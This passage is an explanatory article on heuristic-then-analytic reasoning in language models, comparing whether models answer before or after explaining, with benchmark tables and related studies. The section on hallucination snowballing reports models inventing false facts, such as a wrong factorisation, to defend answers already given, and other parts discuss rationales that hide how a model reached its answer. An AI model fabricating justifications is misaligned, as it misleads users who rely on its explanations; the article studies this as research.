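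The benchmark scores do not capture all of the harm, because an answer with the wrong story fails regardless of the later steps. Those steps could still have warned a person using the model. A model that reads everything might choose the wrong story but report that the donut was inedible, and the mismatch would suggest an error. Storks found cases like this in the earlier RoBERTa system, which worked from states up to stories. In 11.2% of validation cases, it got the physical states in the conflicting sentences right but missed the conflict and chose the wrong story. With deletion, the states can only describe the text that the model kept, so they cannot reveal a conflict in the text it deleted.

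As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest searching over several chains of decisions, keeping more than one candidate at each step and choosing the most probable chain at the end. Suppose the model gives Mary's Story A a 55% chance of being the implausible one and Story B 45%. HAR would keep Story A and delete Story B. But if the best pair of sentences in Story A has a probability of only 20%, and the best states for that pair 30%, the whole chain has a probability of 0.55 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 3%. If the figures for Story B are 90% and 80%, its chain comes to about 32%, and the search would choose Story B.

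They did not try this because it could also improve the competing methods and would complicate the comparison. It would also let the rationale help determine the answer, since the model could reject a story if it found no good explanation for choosing it. This is close to the correction step in the psychological theory, which HAR leaves out. The answer would still depend on the model's probabilities, and a model can assign a high probability to a bad explanation.

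### What deletion guarantees

Deletion does guarantee one part of context faithfulness. When the model predicts the donut's states, its input contains only the two chosen sentences and the entity's name, so no other sentence can directly influence the prediction. If the model read every sentence, researchers would have to test for such influence.

The guarantee covers only the final step, because the model read much more text when it chose the story and the sentences. Even in that step, the model might not use the sentences it is given. It could learn that food in these stories usually goes from inedible to edible, and give that answer whenever the entity is a donut. The answer would then depend on the entity's name and a pattern learned in training, even though the input contained only the cited sentences.

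Sometimes the remaining text is not enough to support the answer. In another Tiered-ProPara case, about a steam engine, the question is what happens to water, and the correct sentence is just "Creates steam." The earlier sentence about heating the water tank explains this, but FCGLI-HAR would delete it before the final step. The model could still answer "steam", because steam is the only substance left to choose, but the remaining text would no longer show that the steam came from water.

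Working on other tasks, Richardson and colleagues trained a model to judge statements without seeing the story, to test how well it could do from patterns in the statements alone. It did worse than even their weakest model that read the story. It would be useful to run a similar check on FCGLI-HAR by training the final layer on the entity's name with no sentences. The closer this version's score came to the full model's, the less reason there would be to think the rationale depends on the sentences it cites.

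## Prompting a model to decide first and justify afterwards

The prompted form of HAR involves no training and deletes nothing. On TRIP, it more than doubled the number of answers that one model fully justified, compared with either of two more conventional prompts. But those prompts also gave the model less information, so the comparison cannot show that deciding first caused the improvement.

### The prompt

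Zhang and colleagues call this form ICL-HAR, where ICL stands for in-context learning. For TRIP, the prompt starts with a list of possible physical states and a short example of each. For instance, the cereal was edible before Tom ate it, and the microwave is unpowered after he unplugs it. The list gives the model the vocabulary it needs for scoring and takes up about 70% of the prompt, which is roughly 3,800 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

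Four solved pairs of stories follow. Each gives both stories and then the answers in HAR's order: the more plausible story, the two conflicting sentences in the other story, an object's state after the earlier of those sentences, and its state before the later one. The prompt ends with a new pair, and the model continues from there.

In one of the new pairs, Ann is packing for a camping trip. In sentence 1 of the implausible story, she opens her toolbox and realises that someone has taken all her tools. In sentence 2, she takes out an axe, a pair of scissors and some rope. The model correctly picked the other story as the plausible one and said that sentences 1 and 2 conflict. It then wrote that the tools were "no longer existent" after sentence 1 and that the things Ann took out were "existent" before sentence 2. Stolen tools still exist, but the model has to choose from the labels on the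 list.

Before naming a state, the model also copies the sentence that the state belongs to, so the relevant text appears again right next to where the model uses it.

The Tiered-ProPara prompt works the same way but needs no list of states, because the last answer is an entity from the passage. In the steam engine example, the model identifies the passage in which water turns into something else, then the sentence where this happens, and then what the water becomes, which is steam.

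Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments on text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, and LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had released to researchers. LLaMA could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so they shortened the list for it and tested it on a filtered version of TRIP. This version includes only explicit conflicts between the six most common pairs of states, such as broken and functional or inedible and edible. LLaMA's test was therefore easier than InstructGPT's, and their TRIP scores are not comparable.

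### The two baselines

The main baseline, ICL-U (U for "unstructured"), splits the task into three separate prompts, one for choosing the more plausible story, one for finding the conflicting sentences and one for identifying the physical states. Each prompt contains both stories and four worked examples of its single step. A program then combines the three answers and scores them as if they were one chain.

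ICL-CoT adds a chain of thought to each of these prompts. Zhang and colleagues prompted InstructGPT with "let's think step by step" to explain the step in question, for both the worked examples and the new stories, and pasted its explanations into the prompts. They used these explanations for LLaMA too because they expected them to be better than LLaMA's own. LLaMA's ICL-CoT scores therefore reflect how well it could use another model's reasoning.

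According to the project's code page, *Heuristic Analytic Reasoning*, the researchers added this baseline while responding to the paper's reviewers. They found that the explanations mostly went through the stories sentence by sentence and added nothing useful. That may accurately describe what this model did with a generic instruction, but it is weak evidence about chain of thought in general, because nobody wrote or checked good explanations for the model to imitate.

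### The results

All scores are percentages. These are InstructGPT's:

| Benchmark | Score | ICL-U | ICL-CoT | ICL-HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP | Accuracy | 70.9 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| TRIP | Consistency | 40.7 | 40.7 | 47.9 |
| TRIP | Verifiability | 7.1 | 10.8 | 23.9 |
| Tiered-ProPara | Accuracy | 54.9 | 50.7 | 54.9 |
| Tiered-ProPara | Consistency | 17.4 | 19.2 | 31.5 |
| Tiered-ProPara | Verifiability | 5.2 | 7.5 | 20.7 |

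And these are LLaMA's, with the filtered version of TRIP:

| Benchmark | Score | ICL-U | ICL-CoT | ICL-HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP (filtered) | Accuracy | 70.4 | 74.6 | 55.6 |
| TRIP (filtered) | Consistency | 42.3 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| TRIP (filtered) | Verifiability | 14.8 | 19.7 | 35.2 |
| Tiered-ProPara | Accuracy | 51.2 | 57.3 | 41.8 |
| Tiered-ProPara | Consistency | 3.8 | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| Tiered-ProPara | Verifiability | 1.4 | 4.2 | 13.1 |

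HAR had the highest consistency and verifiability in every comparison. All its gains over both baselines were statistically significant by McNemar's test, except LLaMA's gain in consistency on TRIP. LLaMA's percentages are consistent with a test set of 142 story pairs, so that gain would be only three stories.

The percentages for InstructGPT are consistent with 351 story pairs. Assuming that total, it fully justified 25 answers with ICL-U, 38 with ICL-CoT and 84 with HAR. Changing the prompt thus made a large improvement, but about two-thirds of the roughly 255 right answers under HAR still lacked a fully correct justification.

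With prompting, HAR mostly helped the model with the last step, getting the states right, whereas with fine-tuning it mostly helped the model find the right sentences. When InstructGPT had found the right sentences on TRIP, it also got the states right 17% of the time with ICL-U and 50% with HAR. If this rate had stayed at 17%, HAR's better choice of sentences would have added only about 4 of the 59 extra justified answers.

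LLaMA's rate for the last step rose from 35% to 79%, but this step is easier on the filtered test than it sounds. In all six remaining pairs, the state after the earlier sentence is the bad one (broken, inedible, unpowered) and the state before the later sentence is its opposite. The worked examples show the same pattern, so once LLaMA had picked the right object and attribute, it could fill in both states without working out how each sentence affects the object.

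### The fall in LLaMA's accuracy

Under HAR, LLaMA's accuracy at choosing the plausible story on TRIP fell from 70.4% to 55.6%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a drop is not necessarily a problem, because accuracy far above the other two scores is a sign of unsupported answers. The share of LLaMA's right answers with full support did rise from 21% to 63%. But the gap between accuracy and the other two scores narrowed partly because LLaMA gave fewer right answers, which doesn't help someone who needs to know which story is plausible.

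They suggest that LLaMA, as the smaller model, coped less well with long prompts and long outputs. The cause must be something in the prompt, such as the longer worked examples, because under HAR the model writes its choice of story first, so the length of the output can't affect that choice.

The Tiered-ProPara scores cast doubt on a more basic assumption of HAR, that the first decision is the easy one. With HAR, InstructGPT picked the right passage 54.9% of the time and LLaMA 41.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The fine-tuned models scored about 95% on the same task. For the prompted models, the "heuristic" decision was close to a guess, and the justification usually depended on it. HAR still raised their verifiability, but most of their answers were unsupported, and many justified the wrong passage.

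### Explicit and implicit conflicts

InstructGPT's test included both kinds of conflict in TRIP. The percentages are consistent with 180 explicit conflicts, like Mary's inedible donut, and 171 implicit ones, like Tom's cold soup.

| Method | Explicit: consistency | Explicit: verifiability | Implicit: consistency | Implicit: verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL-U | 42.2 | 10.0 | 39.2 | 4.1 |
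| ICL-CoT | 41.7 | 16.7 | 39.8 | 4.7 |
| ICL-HAR | 53.3 | 36.1 | 42.1 | 11.1 |

HAR raised verifiability by 26 points for explicit conflicts and by 7 for implicit ones. Both scores roughly tripled, but the implicit gain amounts to only 12 stories, from 7 to 19. (The paper's text gives HAR's score for implicit conflicts as 11.3%, which is the fine-tuned model's figure in the same table.)

The explicit score is also the better one to compare with LLaMA's. InstructGPT's 36.1% is close to LLaMA's 35.2%, even though InstructGPT had to choose from the full list of states. Much of LLaMA's apparent lead on TRIP therefore probably comes from the filtering.

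### What the baseline did not tell the model

ICL-U differs from HAR in more than the order of the answers. In its prompt for physical states, the model gets both stories and must supply, in effect, a state "after" and a state "before". The prompt doesn't specify which story is implausible or which sentences conflict, so the model has to find the conflict again, without access to its answers to the other two prompts.

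The sentence prompt might lead the model to sentences 4 and 5 of Mary's implausible story, while the state prompt leads it to describe the fridge in sentence 2. The description may be true, but it doesn't explain the conflict in sentences 4 and 5, so the combined answer fails. The sentence prompt has a similar weakness, because the model names a story again and can name a different one from the one it chose in the first prompt.

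ICL-CoT has the same gap. Its instruction for the last step tells the model to think about which physical states conflict "in two sentences in one story", without naming the sentences or the story. Under HAR, the model has already written down which story and which sentences, and it copies out each sentence before giving a state. This very likely helps, whatever one thinks about heuristics and analysis.

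The same point applies to a suggestion Zhang and colleagues make about consistency. They treated choosing the story and choosing the sentences as two heuristic steps, and noticed that the second improved when it followed the first. They suggest that the steps may lie on a spectrum from heuristic to analytic. A simpler reading is that finding two conflicting sentences is easier once the model has chosen which story to search.

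Testing the effect of order would require a control with the same information in the opposite order. The model would write a single chain that starts with the physical states: the donut is inedible after Mary throws it away, but it must be edible before she eats it, so sentences 4 and 5 conflict, which makes the other story more plausible. Each step could use the previous ones, as in HAR. If this chain did as well as HAR, the benefit would come from linking the steps. If it did worse, that would support deciding first.

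Zhang and colleagues did not run such a chain. They expected it to fail because a model that starts with states has ten sentences and many objects to consider. That reasoning is sensible, but ICL-CoT doesn't test it, because ICL-CoT puts an explanation before each answer without connecting the answers to one another. Storks later compared the two directions on a different task, judging from video frames whether someone had carried out an instruction.

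### Removing the irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues argue that HAR works because the early decisions direct the model to the relevant text, so it reasons better about that text. They support this explanation with measurements of LLaMA's attention weights and test it more directly in an experiment they call prompt chaining.

Like ICL-U, prompt chaining uses three prompts, but each one depends on the previous answer. The first asks the model to choose the story. The second contains only the chosen story and asks for the sentences. The third contains only the chosen sentences and asks for the states. Prompt chaining is the prompted equivalent of the fine-tuned form, since the removed text cannot distract the model. If focus explains HAR's gains, prompt chaining should do at least as well as HAR.

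| Benchmark | Model | Method | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability | Final step right, given right sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP | InstructGPT | ICL-HAR | 72.6 | 47.9 | 23.9 | 50 |
| TRIP | InstructGPT | Prompt chaining | 70.4 | 39.6 | 12.8 | 32 |
| TRIP | LLaMA | ICL-HAR | 55.6 | 44.4 | 35.2 | 79 |
| TRIP | LLaMA | Prompt chaining | 70.4 | 40.8 | 28.2 | 69 |
| Tiered-ProPara | InstructGPT | ICL-HAR | 54.9 | 31.5 | 20.7 | 66 |
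| Tiered-ProPara | InstructGPT | Prompt chaining | 54.5 | 36.2 | 18.8 | 52 |
| Tiered-ProPara | LLaMA | ICL-HAR | 41.8 | 17.8 | 13.1 | 74 |
| Tiered-ProPara | LLaMA | Prompt chaining | 51.2 | 21.6 | 17.4 | 81 |

On TRIP it did clearly worse. InstructGPT's verifiability was 12.8%, barely above the 10.8% with ICL-CoT, and its consistency was slightly lower than with ICL-U. LLaMA's accuracy recovered, which fits the idea that the long HAR prompt had caused the drop. LLaMA chose the right story 21 more times than under HAR but fully justified 10 fewer answers.

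This counts against the simplest version of the focus explanation, in which irrelevant text confuses the model and HAR helps the model ignore it. If that were right, removing the text entirely should have helped even more. A weaker version remains possible, in which HAR points the model to the relevant sentences but the rest of the text is also useful. LLaMA's verifiability with prompt chaining was still nearly twice its score with ICL-U, so passing on the earlier decisions probably helps.

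On Tiered-ProPara, however, both models found the right sentence more often with prompt chaining than with HAR. LLaMA's verifiability also rose, while InstructGPT's fell slightly.

One possible reason is how the two benchmarks pair their texts. The two stories in a TRIP pair differ in only one sentence, which in Ann's case is the first. A model that sees both stories can find this sentence by comparing them, and it is almost certainly half of the answer. Prompt chaining removes the other story, so the model loses this clue. In Tiered-ProPara, the paired passages describe different processes, such as a steam engine and a plant taking up water, so the rejected passage offers no such clue and only distracts the model.

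The scores for implicit conflicts fit this account, since comparing the two stories should help most where the conflict is hard to see. With prompt chaining, which showed InstructGPT only the implausible story, the model found the right sentences in 31.6% of implicit cases, against 39.2% with ICL-U. For explicit conflicts, prompt chaining did better than ICL-U, 47.2% to 42.2%. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and differences in prompt wording could also have contributed. A simple test would be to replace the plausible story with an unrelated one and see whether HAR's advantage over prompt chaining disappears.

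If the comparison does matter, HAR's rationales on TRIP leave out part of how the model reached them. A model could find sentence 4 because it differs between the stories, and then correctly explain that the donut is inedible. The rationale would be coherent and might well depend on the sentence it cites, but it would not mention that the model found that sentence by comparing the stories.

Prompt chaining rules this out for the later steps, because the rejected story is no longer in the prompt. Like deletion in the fine-tuned form, it also guarantees that no other sentence in the stories directly influences the final step. On TRIP, prompt chaining produces less coherent rationales than the other version of prompted HAR, although it gives the stronger guarantee of context faithfulness.

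### Whether newer models still have the problem

Both models are old, and OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-002. Other researchers can recheck its scores from the outputs that Zhang and colleagues released, but they cannot run it on new stories. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of HAR on a current model. Storks's 2024 dissertation describes the same experiments with the same two models.

There is better evidence that newer models still have the problem HAR addresses. On the Italian stories that Bengoetxea and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-70B recognised 95.7% of the stories with a replaced sentence as implausible. In 74.4% it also found the conflicting sentences, and in 47.0% it got the whole chain right. It scored lower, at 88.5%, 55.7% and 25.4%, on stories made implausible by swapping two sentences, so that George, for example, puts a glass in the microwave before filling it with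 water. Edibility, the state in Mary's story, was one of the hardest states. The model with the best overall verifiability in Italian got only 1 of 22 such cases fully right.

*World Models in Words*, a 2026 audit by Emmanuelle Bourigault at Oxford, includes more recent models. Each model received a diagram or a scene and a physics question. It had to write down the initial state, the change and the physical rule behind it, the resulting state and then its answer. A program checked whether the parts were consistent with the picture, with basic physics and with one another. For instance, if a model wrote that the net force on a cart points right but the cart accelerates left, its account was invalid even if its final answer was correct.

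The share of correct answers that came with an invalid account ranged from 18% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with GPT-5.5 at 24% and GPT-4o at 31%. The more accurate models had lower rates, so models released since then may well do better. Predicting how the state would change was the hardest part for most of the models. GPT-4o scored 19 points lower when Bourigault supplied only the correct initial state than when she also supplied the correct change. In TRIP, models also have most trouble with what an action does to an object.

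These percentages depend heavily on the checker, so the range of 18% to 42% is better evidence that the problem persists than of its exact size. In a sample of 400 accounts, human judges agreed with 84% of the errors the checker flagged, and it caught 78% of the errors they found. A stricter version, which added a language model's judgement to the fixed rules, flagged nearly seven times as many errors. On the audit's own diagrams, the four commercial models together answered 79.1% of questions correctly but gave accounts that passed the stricter check for only 36.3%, so at least 54% of their correct answers came with an account that failed it.

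The models in the audit wrote their accounts before their answers, so the mismatch can also occur when the explanation comes first. Writing the account may also have helped them. Claude Opus 4.7 got 73.2% of answers right when it wrote an account first and 31.4% when it had to answer immediately without one. HAR also asks for the decision before any explanation, which is the condition in which this model did badly. The comparison doesn't test HAR itself, since the questions were different and often needed calculation, but it is a reason not to assume that the first decision is always easy.

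Training can also make a model's explanations more coherent without having it decide first. Bourigault trained the Qwen model to prefer a valid explanation over a copy with one physical error in it. The share of its correct answers with an invalid explanation fell from 42% to 25%, and its accuracy rose by two points. The model still gave its explanation before its answer.

Small text-only models have the same problem outside physics. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tests three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on science questions, school mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning, and the rate was highest for the questions that require combining facts. The paper counts reasoning as flawed when it scores below 0.8 on a quality scale, so a different cut-off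 would give different figures. The model with the highest rate also wrote more, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

HAR would be more complicated to test today than in 2023, because many current models write a long chain of thought before the answer that the user sees. A model that starts its visible answer with "Story A is more plausible" may already have worked through the sentences and the physical states in its chain of thought. In that case, the output would follow HAR's order even though the model had not decided first. A fair test would have to switch off the earlier reasoning, or at least record it and check whether the model chose the story before or after working out the physical states.

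## Comparisons of answering first with explaining first

Storks's 2024 dissertation contains the closest test of HAR's order, though it uses a different task from TRIP. Answering first raised one model's accuracy, lowered another's, and made both models' explanations less informative.

### Judging a task from one picture

The task simulates an assistant that watches someone follow a recipe or a manual. A vision-language model must judge from one frame of video, filmed from the person's viewpoint, whether they have carried out an instruction such as "Unclip the pegs on the cloth". Storks used 500 cases, half of them successes. In the other half, the person had not finished, or the frame showed a different action or object, such as someone folding paper instead of cloth.

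The model's explanation is a series of yes-or-no questions about the scene, which it both writes and answers. It answers each question from the frame, then writes the next one based on the earlier answers. It gives its verdict after this dialogue when explaining first and before it when answering first. A verdict given first can affect which questions the model writes but not how it answers them, because its only input when answering is the frame and the current question.

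Many different questions can reveal the same mistake, so Storks did not score the explanations against a fixed set of labels. Instead, a second language model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, estimates the probability $p$ that the person succeeded, given the questions and answers so far. Two quantities follow:

$$\text{relevance} = |p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}|, \qquad \text{informativeness} = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

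Relevance is the difference between the values $p$ would take after a "yes" and after a "no" to a question. Informativeness is 0 when $p$ is 50% and approaches 1 as $p$ nears 0% or 100%. For the instruction about the pegs, suppose the model asks whether there are pegs on the cloth, and $p$ would be 5% after a "yes" and 85% after a "no". The relevance is 0.80. If the model answers "yes", the informativeness is about 0.71.

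Consistency is the average relevance of the questions. Verifiability is consistency multiplied by the informativeness of the best answer that points to the correct verdict. Both scores are zero if the model's verdict is wrong. In the example, a correct verdict of "mistake" would score 0.80 for consistency and 0.57 for verifiability.

These scores share their names with TRIP's but are weaker, because nothing checks whether the answers are true. A model that reports pegs in a picture of an empty kitchen can still score well, as long as "mistake" is the right verdict. The underlying measures also agreed only partly with human ratings (correlations of 0.55 for relevance and 0.32 for informativeness).

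The two conditions also differed in when the questions stopped. When explaining first, the model gave a provisional verdict after every question and stopped once its confidence settled or came close to certainty, with a limit of ten questions. When answering first, the model gave its only verdict at the start, so it couldn't use this stopping rule. Storks instead gave it a fixed number of questions, four for InstructBLIP and three for LLaVA, to match the average in the other condition. Both are small open models with about 7 billion parameters.

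| Model | Order | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Verifiability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Answer first | 59.2 | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| InstructBLIP | Explanation first | 63.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA | Answer first | 65.0 | 21.8 | 6.2 |
| LLaVA | Explanation first | 60.6 | 18.1 | 10.0 |

The two differences in accuracy are about four points each, in opposite directions. If the two conditions were separate samples of 500, the standard error of such a difference would be about three points, so either difference could be due to chance. Storks also chose each condition's confidence cut-off to maximize its accuracy on these same cases. Answering first produced fewer errors at most cut-offs, so the accuracy figures in the table may understate how well it performs.

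Both models had lower verifiability when they answered first. Dividing verifiability by consistency gives the typical informativeness of the best answer. For LLaVA, this was 0.28 when it answered first and 0.55 when it explained first. Part of this difference may come from the stopping rule, which let the explanation-first dialogue continue when a case was still unclear.

Storks thinks this happened because deciding first led the models to generate vague, high-level questions. LLaVA, for instance, generated a question about whether the person was working on the procedure "Pick up the plastic bowls in the cabinet". A question about whether the bowls were still in the cabinet would have been more informative.

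This result counts against the general idea that deciding first improves explanations, but HAR's reasons for deciding first hardly apply to this task. The first decision isn't easy, since both models were closer to guessing than to perfect accuracy. It also doesn't narrow the search, because a verdict of "mistake" leaves the whole picture to examine, whereas choosing Mary's Story B leaves five sentences instead of ten.

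### What the published version kept

Storks chose to put the explanation first for the rest of the project, partly because better questions could then also improve the verdict. The published version, *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection* (Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues, 2024), defines the task so that the questions and answers come before the verdict. It still uses relevance and informativeness, but reports them separately instead of combining them into consistency and verifiability.

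It also bans the words "successful", "successfully", "completed" and "procedure" from the models' questions, to avoid vague ones. All three vague questions that the dissertation quotes contain "procedure", so this rule would have blocked them. Answering first might therefore have done better with the same rule.

The published paper compares the two orders indirectly. Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues also asked the models for a verdict with no explanation. For accuracy, this is much the same as answering first, because a later explanation can't change the verdict. GPT-4o was right in 69.2% of the 2,000 test cases when it answered at once, but in only 55.4% when it questioned itself first. Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 61.0%, while InstructBLIP's rose slightly, from 62.2% to 63.5%.

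When the researchers improved the questions by adding human-written examples and selecting candidates for relevance and informativeness, LLaVA's accuracy with explanations rose from 60.7% to 67.8%, above its accuracy without them. People reached 72% by majority vote on a sample of 100 cases. Explaining first can therefore help or hurt on the same task, depending on the quality of the explanation.

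### Earlier experiments with text

The best-known evidence for explaining first comes from arithmetic. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models worked examples with the reasoning written out and tested them on school mathematics problems. On the hardest set, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems that needed only one step, it made little difference or lowered scores.

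In another test, the worked examples gave the reasoning after the answer. The models did about as well as with no reasoning at all, so the gain depended on writing the steps before the answer. If the reasoning had helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, it should have helped in either order. Developers have since trained what are now called reasoning models to write the steps first.

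Arithmetic has many easy steps and an answer that is hard to guess, the opposite of how HAR's inventors describe everyday physics. Reading tasks with short texts are closer to HAR's tasks. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compares both orders using four models on three such tasks. Explaining first was more accurate in 7 of the 12 comparisons.

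With text-davinci-002, the model later used for HAR, explaining first was five to six points more accurate than answering first on all three tasks. This result is a reason to try explaining first on TRIP, which nobody appears to have done.

Ye and Durrett also scored the explanations, which most comparisons of the two orders don't do. In one of their tasks, an artificial puzzle, a text states, among other things, that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and the model has to say who hangs out with a student. A program checked whether each explanation agreed with the text and whether it supported the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

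| Model | Agrees with text: explanation first (%) | Agrees with text: answer first (%) | Supports answer: explanation first (%) | Supports answer: answer first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 77.2 | 64.0 | 47.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-3 | 59.2 | 52.4 | 64.8 | 83.2 |
| text-davinci-001 | 72.8 | 51.6 | 64.8 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91.6 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 96.4 |

When the four models answered first, their explanations all fitted the answer better but the text worse. A model that has already named the wrong person can support that answer only by changing a fact, such as who the student is. This trade-off did not hold for text-davinci-001 on a second task, with questions about encyclopedia passages, where it did better on both measures when it explained first.

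Answering first has an advantage for anyone who checks the explanation against the text. When text-davinci-001 answered first, it gave a right answer with a true explanation, or a wrong answer with a false one, in 89.6% of the puzzles. When it explained first, the figure was 66.5%, because it more often paired a true explanation with a wrong answer, or a false explanation with a right one. A false statement in an answer-first explanation was therefore a good warning that the answer was wrong.

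### Defending a wrong first answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a model's first answer is wrong, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. (This Zhang is not the author of HAR.) They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question, 500 of each: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 about 17%.

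In one case GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly answered no. The researchers repeated this check for every false claim the models had made to support a wrong answer. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In most cases, then, the models had the relevant knowledge but produced a falsehood to fit an answer they had already given, which the paper calls snowballing.

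The accuracy figures partly reflect the design of the test, because every question of a given kind had the same correct answer. A model that always answered "no" would fail every question about primes. This doesn't affect the main finding, which is about what the models wrote after a wrong answer.

Zhang, Press and colleagues expect snowballing when the prompt leads the model to answer before it explains and the question also needs more successive steps than the model can carry out while producing a single word. Asking the models to think step by step removed the first condition. They then answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong.

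Explaining first did not stop snowballing altogether. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then used the invented flight in later steps. About 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong after thinking step by step involved a snowballed error. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a false statement in the context strengthens the model's association with further false output. This general account covers both orders, because in an explanation-first answer the false statement can be any early step.

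HAR meets the condition of answering first, but everyday physics problems may not need many successive steps. When its first decision is wrong, however, the model has to justify a wrong answer, much as GPT-4 did with 9,677. TRIP's scores don't show how many false physical states HAR produces when justifying wrong decisions.

### Comparisons with newer models

Studies from 2026 still find no order that is best for every model and task. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) used prompts that differed only in whether the answer or the explanation came first. They tested Qwen2.5-VL and the same version of LLaVA that Storks used. On the 70 hardest questions in a test of everyday knowledge about pictures, Qwen got 80.0% right when explaining first and 75.7% when answering first. LLaVA did better when answering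 first, getting 75.7% right compared with 65.7% when explaining first. These are differences of three and seven questions, so they are only suggestive.

The difference was larger when the models had to label a sentence as supported by a picture, contradicted by it or left open. On the more than 5,000 contradictions, Qwen scored 79.2 when explaining first and 52.1 when answering first, on a scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. LLaVA again did better answering first, with 75.6 against 62.4. After further training on explanations in both orders, the gaps shrank to five points or less, and both models scored slightly higher answering first on all three labels.

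Some apparent effects of order are only changes in bias. In another test, the models matched a caption to one of two pictures. When Qwen explained first, it scored 71.5% if the first picture was correct and 55.5% if the second was. When it answered first, it scored 42.5% and 82.5% respectively. Its average was 63.5% explaining first and 62.5% answering first, so order changed which picture Qwen favoured but hardly changed its overall accuracy.

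Liang and colleagues treat agreement between answering first and explaining first as a sign that explanations reflect the model's reasoning. This is a weak test. In their own results, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time on one set of captions, but only because it almost always chose the first picture, and it was right in 0.8% of cases. An explanation that shaped the answer might also change it, which would lower agreement.

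Answering first did clearly better in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a system for choosing between statements about an image. Putting the answer first changed 39 of 500 choices by a 7-billion-parameter model, correcting 29 errors and introducing 8. The paper argues that reasoning about a wrong option can lead a model to choose it. With another model, 3.2% of the explanation-first outputs also ran out of space before giving an answer, though this accounted for little of the difference. By contrast, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a prompt designed to structure a model's reasoning stopped helping once other instructions made the model state its conclusion first.

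Reasoning models complicate the comparison, because they may reach an answer long before they give it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3 models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When the task was to choose a software tool, the answer almost never changed.

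In most of these cases, then, the model would have given the same answer without reasoning, even though its output put the explanation first. The reasoning still mattered in the remaining third of cases, and a model may also use it to check an answer that turns out to be right. Stopping the reasoning early cut about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by about two points.

Diffusion language models fill in a text over several passes and need not work from left to right, so an answer at the top of the output may have been formed after the reasoning below it. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests these models with prompts that require either the answer or the reasoning to come first.

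### When each order should help

A simple calculation helps to explain why the results vary. For a task with a decision and a justification, the chance of getting both right is

$$P_{\text{answer first}} = a \times j_a, \qquad P_{\text{explanation first}} = j \times a_j$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the model decides correctly when it answers first, and $j_a$ is the chance that it then justifies that decision correctly. When it explains first, $j$ is the chance that its justification is correct, and $a_j$ is the chance that it then reaches the correct decision from that justification.

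Answering first works well when the decision is easy and knowing it makes the justification much easier to find. For example, a hypothetical model that correctly picks the implausible story 90% of the time, and correctly justifies half of those choices, gets both parts right in 45% of cases. If the same model could find the conflicting states in only 30% of cases without choosing a story first, explaining first would get both parts right in at most 30% of cases, even if the model always picked the right story afterwards.

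By the same reasoning, explaining first would beat HAR on TRIP with text-davinci-002 only if the model produced the right sentences and states in more than 23.9% of cases, and in somewhat more if it sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from them.

For prime numbers, the balance is reversed. The divisions are easy, but a correct verdict is hard to reach without them, and knowing that a number is not prime doesn't show which factor to look for. In Storks's task with the video frames, the verdict and the questions are both hard, and the verdict helps little with the questions. Neither order has a clear advantage there, which fits the mixed result.

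The number of steps in an explanation also matters. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, ten independent steps are all correct only about 60% of the time. If a model is right more often than that when it answers immediately, a long explanation beforehand adds chances to go wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-4o judged the video frames better without questioning itself.

A wrong first decision does the most damage when no later step can overturn it. One remedy is to check the justification separately. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when it was shown them without the wrong answer. A user of HAR could similarly show a model only the sentence in which Mary puts the donut on a plate and ask whether the donut is still edible. If the reply contradicts the rationale, the user has reason to reconsider the first decision.

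## Other training methods that put the answer before the reasoning

HAR is one of several training methods that put the answer before the reasoning. Most of the others are used because developers have many questions with correct answers but little written reasoning to go with them, so they have a model write the reasoning afterwards. A model trained on this material may write its own reasoning after its answer, before it, or not at all.

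### Rationales placed after the answer

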